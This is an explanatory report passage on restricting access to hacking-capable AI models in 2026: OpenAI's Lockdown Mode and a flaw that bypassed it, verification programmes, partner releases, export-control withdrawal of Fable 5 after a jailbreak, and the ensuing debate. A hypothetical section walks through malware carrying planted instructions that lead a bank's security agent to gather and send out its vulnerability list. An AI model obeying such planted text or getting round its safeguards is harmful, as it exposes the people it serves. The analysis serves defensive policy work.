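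Willison (2026) welcomed the setting because its limits are deterministic and don't rely on another AI model that an attacker could fool. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against someone determined to steal data. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, said the setting was worth the lost features for people at high risk, but was not for everyone.

OpenAI warned that, despite its protections, data might still escape through connected apps or unforeseen combinations of features. It advises administrators to let an app make changes only if they are confident that nobody they distrust can see the results.

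The security company Check Point then found a flaw in the feature that lets ChatGPT preview web pages inside a conversation. The flaw let content escape the restrictions. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that an attacker could have stolen chats from the desktop app without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 5 November. A week earlier, another company had described a separate flaw in the same feature that could let an attacker take over an account.

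TechRadar used Check Point's conclusion as its headline: *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. The limits on browsing did not block a route that their designers had overlooked. But this was an ordinary software flaw, and OpenAI could fix it for all users by changing its own servers. No comparable fix exists for a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

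### When the user wants the harmful result

All these measures protect an honest user from other people's text but do little to stop a user who wants the harmful result. Nikolaou and colleagues state that CaMeL and CaMeLoT both treat the user's prompt as trusted. If the user asks for an attack on someone else's network and the privileged model complies, CaMeL will carry out the plan. It would even make the attacker's agent harder for the victim to disrupt with planted text. Meta likewise lists helping attackers among the threats that the Rule of Two doesn't address.

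The attackers in Cisco Talos's logs ran agents on machines they controlled, with whatever tools and permissions they chose, so they could switch off a sandbox or an approval step that got in their way. Limits on tools would not have stopped Amazon's test of Fable 5 either, because the researchers needed only the text of the model's answer.

An AI company has more control over tools that run on its own servers. It can stop a user from attacking outside systems through those servers, but the user can still copy an exploit out of the conversation and run it elsewhere. To prevent that, the company has to stop the model from producing the exploit or deny the user access to the model.

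## Restricting access: the options and what each one stops

A developer or government can restrict access to a model by blocking a single capability, verifying users, releasing the model only to vetted partners, holding it back for government testing, or withdrawing it from everyone. These options are listed roughly from mildest to strongest, and companies often combine them.

### Blocking one capability

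The mildest option is to let everyone keep their access but block one kind of help. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's Opus 5 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, but classifiers stop it from scanning compiled programs, carrying out penetration tests or generating exploits. Anthropic expected these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Anthropic also says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks, which should help because bypassing a guardrail doesn't give the model abilities it lacks.

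A block like this applies to honest specialists as well as attackers, so Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that relax it for people they have vetted.

### Verifying users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access, all of which now include the company's Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
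| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence of its work, such as a recent credit for finding a CVE or a recognised accreditation. Its staff must pass background checks and use devices that the firm controls. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team Access decisions. Every tier still prohibits some activities, including extortion,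 denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

Anthropic may turn down an honest applicant. An earlier version of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel an organisation to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

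The lower tier of OpenAI's Daybreak programme, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work and is open to individuals aged 18 or over. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that do penetration testing or develop exploits. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. The identity check covers a government ID and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

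The two tiers allow very different requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red members that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

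Blue access removes the filters around the model, so the model's own training must have blocked nearly all of these requests. Saebo and colleagues could not tell whether closed models would comply without their filters. This evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol mostly wouldn't, at least for the most aggressive work. But OpenAI wrote the test itself, and the test measures whether a model responds, which is easier than producing an attack that works.

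On OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members get the same safeguards as everyone else, and only Red members get fewer refusals. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says its vetting checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

### Releasing a model only to vetted partners

Verification lifts restrictions on models that a company may also sell to the public. In a partner release, only the partners can use the model. Anthropic began Project Glasswing as a partner release to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers.

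Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. Each organisation in the June expansion had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Glasswing members are now moving to the Specialized tier of the verification programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the current model is open to vetted defenders and life scientists, and that Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

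Access has widened a lot since April. An independent bug hunter can now apply for a stronger model than the original Mythos, although the safeguards under Defense Access still block much offensive work.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that this approach gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. A developer can also hold back one model while widening access to a weaker one. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed a model called Astra, which had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, and days later offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

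#### Giving customers the results without the model

A company can also give customers a model's output without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service that runs Mythos 5 on a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic is letting security companies build Mythos into their own products on similar terms.

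A service that only scans uploaded code and lists its flaws rules out most jailbreaks, because the user has nowhere to type one. The output can still be harmful. An attacker could upload a copy of a popular open-source program and get a useful list of its flaws, so the service's safety depends partly on enforcing the rule that customers scan only code they own.

#### A known failure of restricted access

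A small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview, the version reserved for partners, on the day in April 2026 that Anthropic announced Glasswing. The group, which communicated through a private Discord channel, guessed the model's web address, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*.

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and that this person's access helped the group get in. The group based its guess on information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks but did not use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

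The group got in through a weakness in a contractor's systems, which the partners' background checks and security keys would not have covered. None of the partners let the group in, so the vetting of partners did not fail here. An unconfirmed report that a China-linked group reached Mythos would, if true, be a more serious failure.

### Government testing before release

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme with three main steps:

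1. The government tests a model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the NSA decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets it.
3. The government and the developer together choose the partners who will have early access.

A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how vulnerabilities are found and patches distributed.

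The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before foreign nationals could use two of its models. The two actions were formally consistent, because Commerce relied on export law and the promise covered only that section of the order. But a developer could no longer assume that cooperating voluntarily would protect it from compulsory measures. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as mandated the government's preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July.

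When its models returned, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. Its own technical staff will work with the government's testers.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials, and share the new safeguards it builds so that they can test them. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication, and the company will take part in the clearinghouse.
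- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for the government's tests.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

These commitments include no deadlines and no definition of a "significant" jailbreak, so it would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken one. But they address a practical problem from June, when the company and the government were arguing over a technique they hadn't tested together.

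Testing stops an attacker only while the model is unavailable. Its lasting benefit is that testers find weaknesses and the developer fixes them, but testers can miss some, as they did with Fable 5.

### Withdrawal under export-control law

A company can choose to withdraw a model, but in June 2026 Anthropic was responding to an order under the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.

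Giving a controlled design to a foreign engineer in Ohio can be an export, just as sending it to another country is. US export regulations treat a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule doesn't cover releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

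Export controls usually go through public rulemaking, which takes time. To act faster, the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the letter can be confidential. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

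#### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks* explains that Anthropic asks for identity documents only in certain situations. Even the documents it accepts for vetted access wouldn't always establish nationality, since a driver's licence usually doesn't show citizenship.

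Business customers made the problem harder, because Anthropic might know that a customer was an American company without knowing who was making each request. Greenberg Traurig warned these customers that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an agent that passed requests to it.

#### The authority that the letter cited

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a statutory provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

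The first provision fits the order poorly because it concerns particular countries and uses, while the order covered all foreign nationals, including citizens of US allies who had no connection to military intelligence.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- The model's weights are clearly technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. Controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and few other people.
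- Some of the model's answers could count as technology if they contained information needed for, say, software that carries out cyberattacks. The letter named the two models, however, and did not mention particular answers.
- Access to the running model is what the order actually cut off, and here the legal basis is weakest. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law fell short.

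The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. If answers can transfer a model's abilities, access starts to resemble a release of the technology. Harvard Law Review is unconvinced, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

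Some export lawyers side with the government. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls the government's case persuasive, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical questions later.

The Next Web (2026) reports that the company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled the matter, so the next developer to get such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

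#### What remained undisclosed

The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and the government has not published its evaluation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?*, adds that no published standard links government test results to restrictions. A developer can't tell in advance which finding would get a model restricted, or what it would have to fix to have the restriction lifted.

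#### The European Union's power

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

A market restriction depends on where a company offers its model. The company could probably comply by closing the service to customers in the EU, without checking anyone's nationality, but attackers elsewhere would keep their access.

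### Who each option stops

The table below shows what each option stops if the company uses it alone and carries it out properly. The entries follow from the rules above and are not test results.

| Option | Anonymous attacker | Vetted insider | User of stolen or resold access | User of open-weight models | Author of planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one capability | Yes, without a bypass | Yes, if the block has no exceptions | Yes, without a bypass | No | Only if the text asks for blocked help |
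| Verify users | Yes, for the unlocked capabilities | No | Partly | No | No |
| Release to vetted partners | Yes, for that model | No | Partly | No | No, but there are fewer agents to target |
| Government testing | Until release | Until release | Until release | No | Until release |
| Withdrawal | Yes, for that model | Yes, for that model | Yes, for that model | No | Only if the agent stops running |

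Vetting works best against anonymous attackers. Most of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs got help just by claiming they had permission. Getting help with exploit development would be much harder if they first had to show that they had a registered company and certified staff. They could still try to bypass the public model's safeguards.

A vetted insider is a real security professional who misuses approved access. Vetting doesn't stop this person, and may give them a model that completes 95.0% of advanced requests. Caps on user numbers limit how many such insiders there can be, and stored records help investigators identify them afterwards. Some organisations are exempt from data retention in Anthropic's programme, which makes misuse by their staff harder to detect.

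Technical measures can prevent some theft of access. A physical security key protects an account even if someone steals the password. Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer allow long-lived keys in that tier. Resale is harder to prevent, because a dishonest member can sign in properly and pass along other people's requests. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid members to give outsiders access without approval, but enforcing that rule depends on noticing unusual activity.

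None of these options affects someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7. Restrictions on a closed model can keep an ability from attackers only until open models have it too, which is why Anthropic describes Glasswing as giving defenders time.

### Planted text and the vetted user's agent

An outsider doesn't need an account if a vetted user's agent reads text that the outsider wrote. Security work makes this likely, because analysts handle files from attackers every day. Suppose a bank has Defense Access and uses an agent to examine suspicious software:

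1. An attacker writes a piece of malware that contains instructions for any AI agent that reads it, and sends it to the bank.
2. The bank's security team gives the file to its agent. Malware analysis is one of the uses for which Anthropic approved the bank.
3. The planted text tells the agent to collect the bank's list of unrepaired vulnerabilities, check which ones are real and send the results to an outside address.
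4. If the model follows the text, the hacking classifiers may not intervene, because checking vulnerabilities is also approved work for this customer.
5. The results leave through any outside address that the agent can reach.

Anthropic would have verified the bank correctly, and the bank's staff would have done nothing wrong. The attacker would gain even if the agent skipped the checking and just sent the list, which takes no hacking ability.

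This example is hypothetical, and none of the documented cases involves planted text taking over a vetted user's agent. Tests on Cline's issue-sorting agent showed that the separate steps are realistic. But a model that recognised the instructions in the malware, as Claude did with hackerbot-claw's injections, would stop the attack at the fourth step.

Vetting could make a successful injection worse, because it gives the agent a more capable model with fewer blocks, and security teams tend to connect their tools to sensitive systems. Withdrawing the model would help only if the bank switched the agent off. If the bank moved the agent to an older model, it might become easier to hijack, as happened when Fable 5.1's requests fell back to Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding tests.

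The programmes' rules address this danger unevenly. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to control their outbound network connections, which could block the last step of the attack. Its listed requirements for Defense Access cover only sign-in methods and API keys, although that tier includes malware analysis. OpenAI advises all Daybreak members to run security work in a sandbox, away from sensitive production systems and the open internet. It also encourages members who use Codex to turn on automatic review of actions that need extra permissions.

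A scanning service that returns only findings and patches is better protected. In Anthropic's version, a person has to approve every patch before anyone can apply it. Text planted in the scanned code might still make the scan miss a flaw or suggest a bad repair, but the customer can't be tricked into giving the model wider permissions, because the service doesn't offer any.

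## Arguments over restricting access after a bypass

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government both accepted that a government may sometimes restrict a dangerous AI model. Centre Law Group points out that they disagreed about how serious a bypass has to be before access is restricted, and how officials should decide. Others took one side or the other, and a few rejected the terms of the argument.

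### The safeguards were the reason for release

David Sacks set out the government's main argument the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating the public model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. He also accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

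The argument is strong because it starts from Anthropic's own position. The company considered the model too dangerous to sell to everyone without safeguards, and released Fable 5 because it trusted the safeguards. If people can easily get past them, the reason for holding the model back applies again. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that was not a party to the dispute, similarly argued in *AISN #75* that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to jailbreak, the model could pose foreseeable risks large enough to bring in the government if they came from any other technology.

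Sacks's argument holds only if a bypass opens up most of what Mythos can do, and Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to do only one kind of work. However, Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that report is right, the order was much more reasonable than its critics think.

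Nobody has published evidence that six companies completely unlocked Fable 5. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, people familiar with Amazon's concerns described a more limited jailbreak that let the model write proofs of concept. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked that one technique and promised closer cooperation, which would have been a lenient response if six companies had completely unlocked the model.

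Supporters of the order could still argue that a developer that relies on safeguards to justify a release should have to prove that a bypass is narrow, rather than the government having to prove that it is broad. That seems fair if the developer gets the details of the finding and enough time to test it, but Anthropic says it got neither.

### No safeguard is fully robust

Anthropic says that developers probably can't make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that someone is likely to find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official could conclude from this that a model that would be too dangerous without safeguards should never be sold to the public.

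Anthropic answers with what it calls defence in depth. It tries to ensure that jailbreaks that are easy to find are narrow and that universal ones are very hard to find, and it monitors use so that it can quickly shut down successful attacks. It claims this makes the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market.

The claim depends partly on how fast the monitoring works. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's monitoring caught the attackers only after they had broken into several organisations. Fable 5 has much stronger classifiers than Claude had then, so the comparison isn't exact, but officials still had some reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

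Some people outside the government wanted stricter control even before Fable 5 existed. In May 2026 more than 60 allies of President Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve the most powerful models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that this put them at odds with the White House, where even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

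They asked for approval before release, so their letter isn't support for withdrawing a model afterwards. Prior approval might not have prevented the June dispute, since government testers examined Fable 5 before its release and Amazon's researchers still found a new bypass within days.

### Stopping harm before a repair

An attacker can use a bypass the day they learn of it, while the developer may need weeks to train a new classifier. Centre Law Group therefore calls a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice, since a government can later restore access to a model but nobody can take back stolen data.

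In an Axios interview quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Another official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", according to a passage cited by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

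The security specialist Bruce Schneier argues in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that a delay is useful only if people do something with it. He assumed in June that other leading models were no more than a few months behind Fable 5 and open models less than a year behind, so a ban could only postpone the problem. He would like countries to use the time to agree on a common response, but he sees no institution that could bring them together.

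A more practical use of the time was to find and repair flaws before attackers got similar models. Glasswing partners were doing this with Mythos, but the June order took Mythos 5 away from them too, and two weeks passed before the government let any American partners have it back. An order covering only Fable 5 would have served the aim of buying time much better. The government hasn't said whether it strengthened any of its own systems in those weeks.

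### The experts' letter and the size of the uplift

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. News reports disagree about the number of signatories because people kept adding their names:

| When | Signatories | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Evening of 14 June | Over 40 | Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) |
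| Morning of 15 June | 54 | Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models* |
| Evening of 15 June | Roughly 100 | Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* |
| 16 June | Nearly 150 | Axios |

The signatories asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks through an open, scientific process in future. They accepted that Anthropic's new models were "quite good at finding flaws and weaponizing exploits", but argued that several other models were too, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi. Anthropic's retests later supported that argument, at least on the tasks in Amazon's report.

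The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that if the technique also works on GPT-5.5 and the danger is real, the government should have restricted GPT-5.5 as well. An official could accept this and propose restricting both models. After all, Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary that all the leading models worried him.

The number of signatures shows how widely security professionals objected to the order. It is weak evidence that the bypass was minor, because hardly any of the signatories had read Amazon's report. Some of them also run security companies, which have a commercial interest in getting the best models.

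Officials could reply that known flaws are dangerous too. The NCSC has predicted that AI tools will almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting them, but that prediction applies to every capable model, not only Fable 5.

Schneier opposed the order, but his essay contains a better reply. He thinks Fable 5 stood out because it needed so little expertise from the user. Skilled developers could already get similar results from other models by building elaborate software around them, but Fable 5 could work out how to reach a difficult goal on its own. A retest by specialists would miss this advantage, because specialists know how to get good work out of a weaker model.

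There is some evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's misuse data, says Anthropic found signs that attackers with little skill were working at the level of far more capable ones. Cisco Talos saw less of this, since the novices in its sample mostly ended up with crude tools. Amazon's technique also required researchers to carry out several steps manually. So novices may gain a lot from models like Fable 5, but nobody has shown that they would gain much from asking Fable 5 to "fix this code".

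### Whether defenders lose more than attackers

The signatories' other main argument was that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. There is good evidence that defenders had something to lose. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Earlier work with Opus 4.6 had helped uncover 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. The efforts may have differed in scope, so these figures don't measure how much better Mythos is. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found that Mythos could combine minor bugs and write proofs of concept to check whether attackers could exploit them.

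Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that banks and other critical services should scan their own systems with the best AI available. He added that the US damages its own security if its allies can't do the same.

But all these examples involve Mythos, and Fable 5 was much less useful for security work. According to CyberScoop, the signatories themselves complained that its guardrails were so sensitive that they became a joke among security workers on launch day. Most defenders therefore can't have lost much when Fable 5 went offline, while the Glasswing partners suffered the serious loss.

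The signatories' two arguments are also in some tension. If other models are about as good as Anthropic's, defenders can switch to them just as attackers can. If Anthropic's models are much better, a suspension hurts defenders a lot, but it also hurts attackers who know a way past the safeguards. Both arguments can hold only if Anthropic's models are about as good as others on easy flaws but much better on hard ones, and the bypass helped only with the easy ones. That may well be true, but nobody has published a test of the technique on hard flaws.

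Abrupt withdrawal also has drawbacks. William Wright, who runs the security company Closed Door Security and did not sign the letter, told Poireault that the worries about jailbreaks seemed real. But he thought cutting off access so suddenly would cause chaos for Anthropic and any critical industries that used the models.

### What attackers were using by November 2026

Critics of the order said that attackers would use other models, and the evidence since then mostly supports them. In July, researchers told Axios that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Axios, 2026). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare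 for AI-powered attacks (*OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, Axios, 2026).

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC found that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

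Restricting a closed model doesn't affect attackers who use open ones, but it can limit resold access, because the reseller needs an account with the company. Withdrawing the model would end the resale. Better identity checks and a search for accounts that behave like resellers might also end it, while letting honest customers keep the model. The resale market also suggests that some attackers think closed models are worth the effort, although they may just find resold access cheaper or easier than running an open model themselves.

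If good security practice would have stopped nearly all of these attacks, it was probably a better defence against them than keeping the most capable model off the market. But novel attacks may be rare partly because companies restrict the models best able to carry them out. The NCSC's evidence can't show whether the restrictions are working or unnecessary.

There are no good figures for how many attackers use open models, resold access or ordinary accounts. Cisco Talos's logs mostly involved closed models, but the attackers who carelessly exposed those logs may not be typical. Anthropic can detect misuse only of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya notes that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. Nobody appears to have measured whether attacks fell while Fable 5 was offline, which would be difficult because the model had been public for only three days before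 the order.

### Whether the same standard would stop every release

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. Every current model has narrow jailbreaks, so the argument holds if the jailbreak was the government's only reason.

A defender of the order could propose a narrower standard, under which the government should recall a model if someone bypasses its safeguards and its developer considers it too dangerous without them. Few models met both conditions in June. But this standard would discourage candour, because a developer could avoid a recall by never admitting that its model was dangerous. It also would not account for how easily the safeguards fail, which differed greatly between companies in Timm and colleagues' tests. The government can measure the models' abilities itself, as the executive order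 of 2 June proposed, rather than rely on developers' descriptions.

Releases continued, and Anthropic brought out stronger versions of Fable in September and November. The government has never said what standard it applied. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited only an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

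Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they didn't follow the voluntary testing scheme, S&P Global reports.

### Doubts about motive

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, told CyberScoop that restrictions on exporting leading AI models may be warranted in some circumstances, but he doubted that this was one of them. He said the administration had repeatedly been willing to weaken other export controls and had made "no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". He questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, and wanted Congress to create a legal framework for testing and approving models.

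Sacks insisted that the order had nothing to do with earlier disputes. But a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had led to the controls, and that the experience had damaged trust. Several sources said officials had told the company this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had dismissed anyone's concerns.

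Officials can reasonably consider a company's attitude, since it affects how quickly they can expect a fix, but it doesn't make the bypass more dangerous. Swire and Transformer both suspect that the government wanted to block the models for everyone, including Americans, and used export law because it was the tool available. If they are right, the danger of foreign access can't have been the only reason.

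Officials with a grudge can still be right about a threat, and the National Security Agency reportedly wanted controls on Anthropic before Amazon tested anything. People remain suspicious because the government has kept its evidence private. If it had published tests of Fable 5 and its competitors, people could judge the order without guessing at motives. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained more generally that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies rather than rules that apply to everyone.

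### Moussouris and the Wassenaar controls

Katie Moussouris opposed the government's order and then the classifier that Anthropic built to get it lifted. In her first post for Luta Security, she argues that defenders need to ask a model to fix the bugs in a file, explain why the repair matters and write tests for it. By that reasoning, blocking those requests harms defence whether the government or the developer does it. In her second post, she says that the danger comes from the bugs, which remain in the software even if a guardrail makes them harder to find.

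Moussouris compares the order to an earlier mistake that she helped correct. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among the US and dozens of other countries to control exports of weapons and of technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software", worded so broadly that they also covered reporting vulnerabilities, responding to attacks and coordinating defence. Someone who urgently needed to share details of a flaw with a colleague abroad might have had to wait for an export licence. Moussouris served on a group of American technical experts who spent years renegotiating the controls and won exemptions for defensive work.

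The analogy works well for the breadth of the two rules. Defenders and attackers use the same descriptions of flaws and proofs of concept, so a rule covering these affects both groups. The June order was broader still, because it applied to every foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic and by the overseas organisations that were using Mythos to repair their own software.

A classifier is a crude substitute for a legal exemption. The law can exempt defensive work because officials can ask who is sending what to whom. A classifier can use only the text and the model's internal activity, and an attacker can write the same request as a defender. A verification programme is the nearest equivalent to the Wassenaar exemptions. Moussouris objected in July that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos. That objection is weaker now that even individuals can apply for Anthropic's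 lowest tier, though a small organisation without security staff is unlikely to apply.

The comparison is less convincing on uplift. Researchers share details of flaws that at least one person already knows about, while a very capable model may find flaws that nobody knows about. An exemption for every request to fix code could therefore give attackers more than the Wassenaar exemptions did, although Amazon's evidence suggests that it would have given them very little.

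Enforcement also differs, because nobody can reliably recover software once it has been sent abroad, whereas Anthropic switched off two models within hours. A control on a hosted model can therefore be much more effective against people who have no alternative. But the Wassenaar controls involved dozens of countries, while the June order bound one company but not its competitors. This made it easier for attackers to switch to a competitor's model, which supports Moussouris's argument.

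Like Moussouris, Swire compares the order to the American controls on encryption in the 1990s. He recalls an awkward split between what people could use at home and what they could share abroad, which lasted until the Clinton administration loosened the rules. The comparison shows how export controls can weaken a country's own products. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas someone can use a model that writes exploits to harm others. The Wassenaar controls are a closer match because intrusion software, like such a model, can be used both to protect people and to harm them.

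Some of the critics' predictions were too pessimistic. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". But by September every user could search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, and OpenAI offered vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic relaxed its rules within two months of the repair, while the Wassenaar renegotiation took years.

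### Restriction under published rules

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that the June order was issued without formal testing or an agreed threshold, and after customers had started using the model. Anthropic also wants a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, without getting overly broad powers. Nothing published about Amazon's technique shows a risk close to that threshold.

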